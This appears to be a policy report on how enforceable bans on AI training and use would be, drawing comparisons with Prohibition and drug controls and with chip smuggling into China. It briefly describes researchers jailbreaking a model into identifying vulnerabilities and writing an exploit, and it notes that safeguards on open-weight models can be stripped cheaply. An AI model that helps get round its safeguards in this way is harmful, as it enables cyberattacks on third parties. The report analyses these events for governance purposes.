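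Baker and colleagues also limit their study to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, whereas Scher and colleagues' plan requires controlling groups of 17 chips. The research on verification offers some support for a ban on training runs the size of Grok 4's, but much less for the stricter limit.

### Stocks and legal uses

AI chips have very few producers, so they clearly meet the first of the conditions that separated lasting shortages of drug ingredients from brief ones. But they do not meet the condition of having few legal uses, because hospitals, banks, film studios and more than a billion chatbot users depend on them in some way.

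Legal use weakened methamphetamine controls because pharmacies had to hand over the pills, and anyone who bought them could then divert them. Customers can rent AI chips over the internet without taking possession of them, so governments could allow most legal uses while the chips stayed in buildings they could watch. This is probably the largest practical advantage a ban on training would have over the drug bans.

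Existing stocks of chips are a more serious problem. Unlike opium, chips are not consumed when used, although they typically last only a few years. Figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that the world's stock at the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 22 million H100s. According to Epoch AI, the stock tripled that year.

If inspectors found 99.9 per cent of those chips, the missing 22,000 would still be enough for seven simultaneous 100-day runs of 10^25 operations each. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total, so they reject plans that would track only new chips.

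### Chip smuggling

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and these controls are the best evidence of how well a government can track chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on the way to legal buyers, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It also estimated the number of dealers in China and how many chips each one sold. The methods gave central estimates of about 530,000 and 700,000. Both involve a good deal of guesswork. For example, Epoch AI assumes that between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggled chips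 are detected, based partly on how often the authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud.

In the largest prosecution on Epoch AI's list, the US Department of Justice charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through another company. Epoch AI counts these as about 141,000 H100-equivalents, though the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China. Nvidia counted about 50,000 fewer chips at the sites of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, than the company had imported, but nobody has proved that the missing chips went to China. In a smaller case, involving Hao Global, a plea deal covers 1,776 H100s that probably went there.

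Newer evidence also suggests that chips are being smuggled into China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (September 2026) describes the difference as consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. An earlier search by CNAS (2025), an American think tank, found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but the researchers considered these data patchy and probably unreliable.

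The 660,000 chips are scattered. Dealers told reporters about orders of 200 or 300 chips, and occasionally 2,000. A very large training run needs its chips in one place, so someone would have to bring all 660,000 together to carry out four runs the size of Grok 4's at once. But a smaller run does not need many chips. The 1,776 chips in the Hao Global case could perform about 6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, six times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

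Smuggling has not made chips very expensive either. Buyers seem to pay smugglers up to about twice the manufacturer's price, whereas Miron estimated that prohibition multiplied the price of heroin by 6 to 19. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 a chip, enough H100s for a run like Grok 4's would cost $4.5 billion, or $9 billion from smugglers. Only a government or a very large company could pay that. But a great many organisations could afford the 290 chips needed to reach 10^24 operations in 100 days, which would cost about $18 million even at the smugglers' price.

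These results come from controls that China does not support. Selling restricted chips is legal there, so American officials have to stop the chips before they reach China, and a dealer in Shenzhen needs little extra payment for risk. Under the MIRI plan, the Chinese government would also look for hidden chips, as West Germany and other producers helped to cut off the powder for Quaaludes. The smuggling figures are good evidence against a chip ban that one country tries to impose on another, but weaker evidence against an agreement that both want to keep. They do show how many chips China would have to find under such an agreement.

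### Fewer chips for the same result

AI developers have no substitute for chips, but better training methods and data keep reducing the computation they need to reach a given level of capability. Barnett cites estimates that this amount has been falling by a factor of 3 to 60 every year.

If a run needs N0 chips today and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the time until it needs only N chips is

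t = log(N0/N) / log(r)

For a run that needs 100,000 chips now, the results are as follows.

| Chips needed | Years from now if r = 3 | Years from now if r = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| 16 | 8.0 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 2.8 |

A data centre with 10,000 chips is probably still easy to find. One with 1,000 may not be, and one with 16 would fall outside the proposed monitoring.

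The calculation assumes that progress continues at a constant rate, that the run takes the same number of days, and that chips do not improve. Faster chips would shorten all of these times, and a developer willing to wait twice as long would need half as many chips. But progress under a ban could be slower than the estimates of r imply, because they come from years when thousands of researchers worked freely with rapidly growing amounts of compute. Sastry and colleagues note that researchers use compute to test new methods, so a ban that took most of it away would probably slow progress. Progress may also slow as researchers use up the easiest improvements.

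Better methods would also weaken a fixed legal limit. After about 5.7 years at the slow rate, or 1.5 years at the fast one, a run of 10^24 operations, which the treaty allows, would match what Grok 4 needed 5 × 10^26 operations to achieve. A run at the limit of 10^25 in S. 5493 would match it after about 3.6 years or one year. Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. Eventually they might have to monitor home computers, but Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

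Sastry and colleagues argue that a regulator who watches the largest projects will still be watching the most powerful AI. Existing capabilities become cheaper to reproduce, but the most capable models keep needing more compute because their developers combine better methods with more chips. This helps a government supervise the leading companies more than it helps enforce a ban, because a model that is dangerous at a certain level of ability remains dangerous when many other groups can build it.

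### Limits on research

To address this, MIRI's draft treaty would also restrict research on making general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, on how to train it outside monitored sites, and on designing or manufacturing better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea and say they are not excited about it, but they think a ban would fail without it. Barnett likewise expects governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

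A new method can also arrive suddenly, with little warning for a regulator who planned for gradual change. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, cut the compute needed for a given result to about a seventh, a gain that would take nearly two years at the slow rate.

Governments would enforce the limits by keeping in touch with researchers in and around the restricted fields, interviewing them about their work, monitoring where they worked, and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to their progress. A government could plausibly keep track of a few hundred people, and a rival would notice if many of them disappeared into a secret project. But around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and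 millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

There are precedents for restricting dangerous research and knowledge. Biologists agreed at a conference in Asilomar, California, in 1975 to avoid certain experiments with DNA that they considered especially dangerous. Since 1946, American law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. The government sued a magazine in 1979 to stop it publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. Secrecy might protect less well against AI, because someone who learned a sufficiently efficient training method might need only ordinary computers, while someone who learned how to build a nuclear weapon would still need uranium or plutonium.

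Limits on research therefore lack most of the advantages of controlling chips. An idea takes up no space, uses no electricity, and can be passed on in a conversation. To enforce these limits, inspectors would have to watch people, as they do under drug laws, although far fewer of them. Barnett points out that limits on human researchers will be much less effective if AI systems can do the research. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic suggests that AI already does a useful share of it.

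### Whether a ban would itself make training more efficient

Just as drug bans favour stronger products, a limit on compute could favour more efficient training. A developer that may use only 10^24 operations, or can obtain only a few hundred smuggled chips, has to get more out of each operation to build a better model. Sastry and colleagues accept that scrutiny of large training runs could encourage research into efficiency. They also note that developers without the best chips have a reason to find ways to use larger numbers of weaker ones.

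Their reply is that AI developers already have a very strong incentive to use compute more efficiently. Companies spend billions of dollars on chips, and one that halves the compute it needs can train a model twice as large for the same money. Prohibition created a new pressure, since most beer drinkers had no reason to want stronger drink before it, but AI developers had this incentive long before anyone proposed a ban. Bootleggers also didn't have to invent anything, because whiskey already existed, whereas AI developers would have to discover better methods with less compute for their experiments.

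The Chinese developer DeepSeek, which works under American export controls, provides a rough test of whether scarce computing power speeds up progress in training efficiency. Its V3 model, from December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. GPT-4 had taken roughly seven times as many 21 months earlier, and V3 outperformed it on most tests. Had the two models been equally good, efficiency would have risen about threefold a year. Since V3 was better, the true gain was larger, but it could easily fall within the range that Barnett cites for the field as a whole. This is only one model, and DeepSeek could also learn from research that others had published, but the example gives little reason to think that scarcity greatly accelerated progress.

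A ban might change who does research on training efficiency more than how much of it gets done. Large companies can now choose between buying more chips and improving their methods. Under a ban, law-abiding companies would do neither, and the remaining research would be done by people willing to break the law or governments outside the agreement. They would be fewer and have less computing power, but they would also be much less likely to publish their findings, so regulators might not know how far the number of chips needed for training had fallen.

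### Distributed training

A group that could not gather enough chips in one place might try to spread the work across several sites. In ordinary training, chips share their results constantly, which requires very fast connections. Researchers at large companies and smaller groups have developed methods that let separate clusters share data less often and in smaller amounts. If these methods become good enough, a developer could train a large model on many clusters, each small enough to be legal.

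Evading a ban by spreading a training run across small groups of chips would be difficult for now. A run of 10^25 operations in 100 days would take about 180 groups of 16 H100s, and one like Grok 4's would take about 9,000. Each group would cost around half a million dollars and need someone to look after it, and any of those people could inform the authorities. More efficient training would make evasion easier, because a run that needs 100 times fewer operations also needs 100 times fewer groups.

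Barnett discusses several responses. Governments could limit the total memory of an unmonitored cluster, since large models need a lot of it. They could also lower the size at which monitoring begins, which would bring more private owners under inspection. Internet providers could look for the regular data exchanges that distributed training produces, although a skilled adversary might disguise them. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on distributed training, but several companies have already published some of the methods.

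### Countries outside an agreement

Much of the enforcement of a training ban depends on cooperation between countries that now compete. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the closest Chinese company might catch up with the leading American models in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the limit elsewhere, another country might catch up in a couple of years. S. 5493 would begin with the United States stopping alone, since it would bind American companies at once and leave foreign ones to later negotiations.

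China has much less compute than the United States, but it may have enough to train advanced AI. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If Colossus 2 is at least as large as the New Carlisle site, Horinger has the computing power of about 49,000 H100s and could perform 10^25 operations in about six days.

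A country that wanted to make its own chips in large numbers would need much longer. ASML's most advanced machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, and Barnett considers new chip production much easier to track than chips already sold. Methamphetamine makers never had to wait that long for new supplies. However, China already makes AI chips, and export controls give it a stronger reason to build its own complete supply chain. Sastry and colleagues warn that this could reduce the concentration that control of compute depends on, though they note that China was seeking independence well before the 2022 controls. Under a treaty that included China, its factories would have inspectors too.

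Whether the United States and China would accept such inspections is uncertain. After decades of hostility, the American and Russian governments allowed hundreds of inspections of each other's nuclear forces under the START treaty, which took effect in 1994. But those inspections counted missiles and warheads, which have no civilian use, whereas AI chips earn money and also sit in military and intelligence data centres. Inspections in Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, would be harder to arrange because China does not recognise its government. Scher and colleagues suggest following the example of nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

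With that cooperation, control of chips could probably prevent the largest training runs for several years if efficiency improves at the slow end of Barnett's range. At the fast end, it might prevent them for only a year or two unless the research limits worked. Inspectors would also have to catch every prohibited run. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a single cluster of only a few. No one has found a way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model.

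## Bans on using AI and other digital services

A government that bans a finished model has to control copies of a file and the few chips needed to run it. This is more like enforcing a drug law than like limiting training, which happens at a small number of large sites. But many people use AI only through a company's servers, and the company can cut them all off at once. A ban on use is therefore likely to work much better against models that stay on those servers than against models people can download.

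### Copying, running and deleting a model

Barnett estimates that the weights of the top open-weight models take up about one terabyte. That much data fits on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit connection can send it in a little over two hours. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold the weights and 16 leave some room for the calculations. Sixteen H100s is also the largest group of chips that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would leave unmonitored. Barnett thinks a catastrophically dangerous model would very likely run on an unmonitored cluster too.

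In one way, AI model weights are harder to suppress than drugs. Users consume heroin, so traffickers have to keep making more and moving it past the police. Weights last indefinitely, and their owner can give away copies without losing anything. If the police destroyed a third of the copies, the remaining owners could replace them within a day.

Running a large model is much more expensive than copying it. Few people could afford the 16 H100s needed to run the best open-weight models at home. Most would have to rent chips, pay someone else to run the model, or settle for a smaller one that works on an ordinary computer. An illegal service with a few hundred customers might fit in a back room, but one with millions would need a data centre, which inspectors would be more likely to find.

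Verifying that a developer has deleted a model is difficult because ordinary training already creates many copies. Developers spread the weights over many chips and save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the unfinished model. Barnett warns that even with tamper-proof records of the whole process, someone might extract the weights through a side-channel attack, which infers what a chip is processing from physical signals such as its power use. This would be easier for the developer than for any outsider. S. 5493 provides for the destruction of any superintelligence. Inspectors could watch a company erase every copy it declared, but they could not prove that it had declared them all.

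Barnett thinks the authorities might still be able to stop a model's weights from spreading if the developer had shared them with only a small group. Once thousands of strangers have downloaded the weights, the authorities would have to monitor every cluster that could run the model.

### Open-weight models already in use

Open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first scored as high as each open-weight model on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows daily until someone publishes a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's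 Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December.

Other estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones differ somewhat. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Open-weight models may therefore look better on public tests than they are in practice. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. If the closed models disappeared, customers could still download a capable open-weight one.

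In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, both chaired by Republicans, jointly reported that businesses across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, perform well and can be freely adapted (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Much of this use is hard to track, because a company can download a model once, modify it, rename it and build it into other products.

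The Chinese models Airbnb uses handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so an investigator looking for such payments would have missed them. Alcohol and drug agents could often trace payments or shipments, but someone who downloads a free model leaves little of either to trace.

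The chairmen compare US companies' use of Chinese AI models with the earlier use of Chinese telephone equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Years after the first official warning, Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment from American networks. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports the chairmen's prediction that removing the models would also take years and cost billions. DoorDash, however, estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. A delay of that length would be a serious inconvenience, but it would give a company little reason to break the law.

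The report focuses mainly on dependence on China, so its warnings about the models partly reflect rivalry with that country. But its account of how hard the models are to trace would apply equally to a model from Amazon.

### The June 2026 shut-off

Closed models are a much easier target for a government, as the Trump administration showed in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had stronger safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to "jailbreak" Fable, or get past its safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one.

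At 5.21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order under export-control law. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had issued the order.

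The order did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic disabled both for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. Moon (2026) reported the suspension in *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* within seven hours of the order's arrival. By comparison, European heroin users had barely felt a shortage four years after the Taliban banned opium.

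The threat of legal penalties seems to have mattered. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the company had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. It publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same day. A large company with known offices and a planned stock-market listing had far more to lose than a bootlegger.

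Anthropic had turned Fable off everywhere, so customers could not get it back by pretending to be in another country. They could still use the company's older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, or go to a competitor. *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) reports that developers and businesses around the world began to reconsider their dependence on American AI. The Chinese company Zhipu launched its open GLM-5.2 model a day after the shut-off. In a Chinese account of the launch, Gao (2026) reported that OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models, promoted a combination of several models as a cheaper substitute for Fable.

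These reports show interest in substitutes, but they do not measure how many people switched. OpenRouter's figures need particular care because its customers are mostly developers who can change models easily. In the week of 7–13 September, they used Chinese models almost three times as much as American ones, measured in tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* also notes that Chinese models had led for twenty weeks in a row, so the shut-off cannot have started the streak, which began well before it, around the start of May.

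The government began to relax the ban on 26 June, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the order. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models for testing. The new classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often, and some users complained that Fable had become worse, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

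It is much less clear whether the shut-off made anyone safer. Anthropic tested the reported technique on other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. One was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models that the US government could not recall. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the government feared that hostile users might find worse jailbreaks later. But if Anthropic was right, attackers could still use other models to find the same vulnerabilities after the order cut the public off from a popular service.

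The order also let Anthropic keep the weights, so the company could restore the service within a day of getting permission. A government that wanted to eliminate a dangerous model permanently would still have to prove that the weights had been deleted and deal with the risk that someone had stolen a copy. The US government also could not have given the same order to a company in Beijing.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

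Three years earlier, on 30 March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority had ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, that a fault had exposed some users' data, and that the company did not check whether users were children. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT, but only for visitors with Italian internet addresses. It restored the service on 28 April after adding privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check.

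Users can easily get around this kind of block with a virtual private network (VPN), which passes their traffic through a computer elsewhere. Someone in Italy who connects through Austria appears to be in Austria. Tor, a free network designed to hide users' locations, works similarly.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) examined the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries who used GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It compared the change in Italian output after the ban with the change elsewhere over the same days. Italian output fell by about 50 per cent in the first two working days, then recovered.

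To study circumvention, Kreitmeir and Raschky used data on Google searches and Tor traffic. They estimated what would have happened without the ban by building a "synthetic" Italy, a weighted mix of other countries whose earlier figures had closely followed Italy's. Interest in tools for getting round censorship rose significantly in the real Italy. They concluded that programmers lost time finding a way round the block and then went back to work.

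Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code after the ban. Experienced programmers became less productive, but only on routine tasks. The 50 per cent fall in the first paper is therefore a poor guide to what a country would lose by banning a chatbot.

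The evidence of circumvention is more useful, but indirect. A person who searches for a VPN may never install one, and neither Google nor Tor data show who reached ChatGPT. Programmers also know more about VPNs than most people, and Italians could still use other AI tools, including Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The block lasted only four weeks, so it doesn't show whether ordinary users would eventually have given up or learned to evade it. It does suggest that a national block deters people mainly by inconvenience, since the service still runs abroad.

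### Limits on children's gaming and social media

China and Australia have gone further than Italy's block by restricting popular services for years at a time. Both restrictions cover only children, who can often borrow an adult's account. A ban on AI for everyone would remove that route, but it would also have to stop adults, who have more money and skill and can legally rent a server.

From November 2019, China limited people under 18 to 90 minutes of online games on most days and three hours on public holidays, with none between 10 pm and 8 am. Games companies had to register players under their real names. In 2021 the government tightened the limit to one hour in the evening, only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

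In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, Zendle and colleagues (2023) compared how common heavy play was before and after the 2019 rules began, using more than 7 billion hours of play from over 2 billion Chinese accounts. An account was 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in any given week afterwards. The researchers had decided in advance that a change smaller than a factor of two would have little practical meaning, so they interpret this as no reduction rather than a harmful increase.

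The data did not include players' ages, which is a serious weakness in a study of a rule for children. If minors made up a fifth of heavy players and half of them cut back, the number of heavy players would fall by only a tenth, and a small rise in adult play could hide that. The accounts also came from one part of the industry, and large publishers may have enforced the rules more strictly. The study is good evidence that heavy gaming did not fall much overall, but weak evidence about what happened to children.

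Tencent, China's biggest games company, reported that under the stricter 2021 rules, minors accounted for 0.7 per cent of the time people spent on its Chinese games in September 2021, down from 6.4 per cent a year earlier. Tencent had a strong interest in pleasing the regulator, and it could count only the minors it had identified. A boy playing on his grandmother's account would be counted as an adult. Tencent used facial recognition to catch some of these players, but a parent who wanted to help could sit in front of the camera.

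Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 took effect on 10 December 2025. It applies to large platforms such as Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, which must take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty. Prohibition also punished suppliers rather than users, but Australian regulators have only a few suppliers to supervise.

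In January 2026 eSafety, the Australian regulator, announced that the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, more than two for each of Australia's roughly 2 million children aged 10 to 15. The removals show that large companies will act quickly when a regulator can fine them. The total is a poor measure of how many children stopped using social media, because many had several accounts, some of those were inactive, and a child can open a new one with a false date of birth.

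eSafety's first survey of parents was less encouraging. Most of those whose children had held accounts before the ban said the children still had one, and in March 2026 the regulator raised concerns about compliance at several of the largest platforms. These are parents' reports from the first months, without a comparison group, and parents may not know about every account. They also reveal little about whether children slept better or felt happier. A longer study with outside academics is meant to answer such questions.

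Part of the difficulty is that Australian platforms have to separate 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds, and software that estimates age from a photograph is least reliable close to the limit. Anthropic faced a similar problem when the Commerce Department told it to exclude foreigners, and solved it by excluding everyone. A company can enforce a complete ban without knowing anything about its users, which is one reason the June shut-off was much faster than Australia's ban.

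### Which bans on use would hold

A ban on a closed model would probably hold if it applied worldwide and the government that ordered it had jurisdiction over the developer. The June shut-off took one letter to one company. The same approach could work against several companies, since only a few offer the most capable closed models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Such a ban would also depend on the developer's security, because it would fail if someone leaked or stole the weights.

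If a model stays available abroad, some people would get around a national block, as they probably did in Italy. The block might still reduce casual use, because many people won't pay for a VPN to ask a chatbot for a recipe. People with a strong reason to use the model, including those the government most wants to stop, would be the least likely to give up. A government could also restrict VPNs, but businesses use them for ordinary security.

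Businesses would be easier to control than individuals, even when they use open-weight models. Airbnb and DoorDash gave Congress detailed accounts of the Chinese models they used when it asked. A large company has auditors, insurers and employees who might report it, and it could usually switch to a legal model. DoorDash estimated that switching would take six months, so the government would need to allow time for it. Small firms and suppliers abroad would be harder to check.

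A ban on AI would be hardest to enforce against private use of downloaded models. To enforce a ban on possession, the police would have to search computers for a file that its owner could encrypt, rename or store in another country. The Volstead Act largely kept federal agents out of private homes. A similar law for AI would need far more intrusive powers to have much effect, and even then the police would mostly catch careless users.

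Open-weight models also limit how long a ban on a closed model can matter. When the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, the model scored higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's measure of general ability. The US government had tried to keep Fable from foreigners less than five months earlier. The House report describes a similar pattern in cybersecurity. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The report adds that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. Unless governments also stop other developers from training and publishing comparable models, cutting off a closed model may delay access to its abilities by only a few months.

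## How selective enforcement and visible costs eroded support for the bans

Millions of people broke the alcohol and drug bans, and the police and courts could deal with only a small fraction of them. Officials had to choose whom to punish, and many people came to see the laws as unfair, corrupt or not worth their cost. A ban on advanced AI would face the same difficulty if people had downloaded copies of a model, because a government can order one company to switch a model off but cannot search every home for copies.

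### More offenders than cases

If N people break a law in a year and the state can handle K cases, an offender's average chance of punishment is K/N. With 10 million offenders and 50,000 cases, that is 0.5 per cent. Someone who broke the law every year for a decade would have about a 5 per cent chance of being punished at least once.

Nobody knows how many people broke federal Prohibition law. Drinking was legal under it, so the offenders were the people who made, sold or carried liquor, including many home brewers. Federal agents made about 132,000 arrests in 1929 and 1930 combined, according to figures in García-Jimeno's *Supplement to "The Political Economy of Moral Conflict"* (2016). If 10 million people a year committed one of these offences, the annual chance of a federal arrest was about 0.7 per cent.

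The average risk of punishment can differ greatly from the risk a particular group faces. Suppose officials bring 40,000 of their 50,000 cases against 1 million offenders in a few poor districts. Those offenders face a 4 per cent chance of punishment. The remaining 10,000 cases are spread across the other 9 million offenders, whose chance is 0.11 per cent. People in the poor districts are therefore 36 times as likely to be punished for the same offence.

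Enforcement can be selective even if nobody is prejudiced. Suppose an agent has 200 working days a year and needs two days to build a case against a bar in a tenement, but 40 days for a hotel with good lawyers. The agent can bring a hundred small cases or five large ones, and a superior who counts arrests will prefer the hundred. President Herbert Hoover appointed the Wickersham Commission in 1929 to study such problems. Its *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931) describes agents who wanted many arrests more than carefully prepared cases. It was "much easier to padlock a speakeasy than to close up a large hotel".

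Liquor prosecutions in the federal courts rose sevenfold in the first five years of Prohibition, and the courts struggled to handle them. Many city prosecutors let defendants plead guilty to a minor offence in return for a light penalty, and on "bargain days" courts dealt with crowds of these defendants at once. In the year to June 1930, 41.4 per cent of federal convictions nationwide led to imprisonment, but in three congested city districts the figure was between 3.9 and 6.3 per cent.

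Bargaining lets courts handle more cases by reducing the penalty in each. A 0.5 per cent chance of a $1,000 fine costs an offender $5 on average. If a court doubles its cases by cutting the fine to $100, the chance of a fine rises to 1 per cent, but the average cost falls to $1. The commission concluded that large bootlegging organisations treated their employees' fines as overhead.

The Eighteenth Amendment gave the states power to enforce Prohibition alongside the federal government, so they could have added their own police and courts. Fewer than half paid for any enforcement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-First Amendment and the End of Prohibition, Part 2* (2023). Many chose to save money and leave an unpopular job to Washington. Every state except Maryland had passed an enforcement law, but New York repealed its law in 1923, and 13 other states had followed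 by the early 1930s.

### Whom Prohibition agents pursued

The Volstead Act's exception for liquor bought before the ban favoured people with money even before agents chose whom to pursue. Anyone who could afford to fill a large cellar could go on drinking legally for years. The Yale Club in New York reportedly laid in a 14-year supply. A labourer who had bought beer by the glass had no stock, and beer was the easiest drink to suppress. Poorer drinkers also risked being poisoned, while wealthy ones could usually get pure liquor. The Wickersham Commission reported that workers resented employers who drank at home while praising Prohibition for keeping the workforce sober.

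The historian Lisa McGirr argues in *The War on Alcohol* that enforcement was much harsher than the popular image of speakeasies and flappers suggests, and fell mainly on poor people, immigrants and Black Americans. Garb (2017) reports in *Racism Runs Dry*, a review of the book, that McGirr cites several studies in which police targeted working-class homes at significantly higher rates than wealthier ones. Small rural bootleggers spent years in federal prison while large producers kept making money. After a Chicago mayor adopted a "zero-tolerance" policy, the caseload of the city's district courts rose within a year to more than twice its 1923 level.

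Research from the period, however, makes it harder to argue that the police arrested immigrants more than others. In an interview for the Carnegie Council's *The Crack-Up* (2019), McGirr said the social scientist Edith Abbott had found that immigrants were less likely than people born in the United States to be arrested, including for liquor offences. McGirr used this finding to rebut a temperance group's claim that foreigners made up 75 per cent of offenders in Indiana.

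The two findings can be partly reconciled. Abbott's foreign-born category excluded the American children of immigrants, who often lived in the same raided neighbourhoods. Arrests were also concentrated in the South, where few immigrants lived. By García-Jimeno's figures, the region had about 31 per cent of the population but about 41 per cent of federal liquor arrests in 1929 and 1930. Many of those arrested were probably poor moonshiners, white and Black. The evidence that enforcement fell on the poor is therefore stronger than the evidence that the police singled out immigrants.

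Immigrants also faced enforcement by the Ku Klux Klan, which does not appear in arrest statistics. McGirr calls the federal force "puny" compared with its task, and the Klan offered to do the work instead. The Klan of the 1920s was strong in the Midwest as well as the South, and it recruited white Protestants by promising to clear out bootleggers. In Williamson County, Illinois, its violent liquor raids drove many immigrants away. In Colorado Springs, it used its power against other bootleggers to take over the trade.

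Some offenders could bribe officials to avoid arrest. Federal agents were poorly paid and had little training, while the illegal alcohol trade had plenty of money for bribes. A review of McGirr's book for the Society for U.S. Intellectual History (S-USIH) notes that poorer communities could not afford to buy their way out of trouble as affluent people could. The Wickersham Commission listed prosecutions that involved the police and officials of whole communities, and described politicians who pressed the authorities to grant industrial alcohol permits or leave abused permits in place.

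### Crack, powder cocaine and cannabis

In 1986, Congress wrote a well-known inequality into American drug law. A dealer caught with 5 grams of crack received at least five years in prison, the same minimum as for 500 grams of powder cocaine. Crack is powder cocaine cooked with baking soda and water, so a dealer could greatly increase the likely sentence by cooking the powder.

In a 1991 national survey, 52 per cent of people who had used crack in the past year were white and 38 per cent were Black. But in 1992, more than 90 per cent of the people sentenced in federal court for crack offences were Black. The comparison is imperfect because federal courts mostly sentence sellers, while the survey counted users, including people who had tried the drug once. Supporters of the 1986 law believed that crack was more addictive and brought more violence to the places where it was sold. About half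 of the Black members of the House voted for the law.

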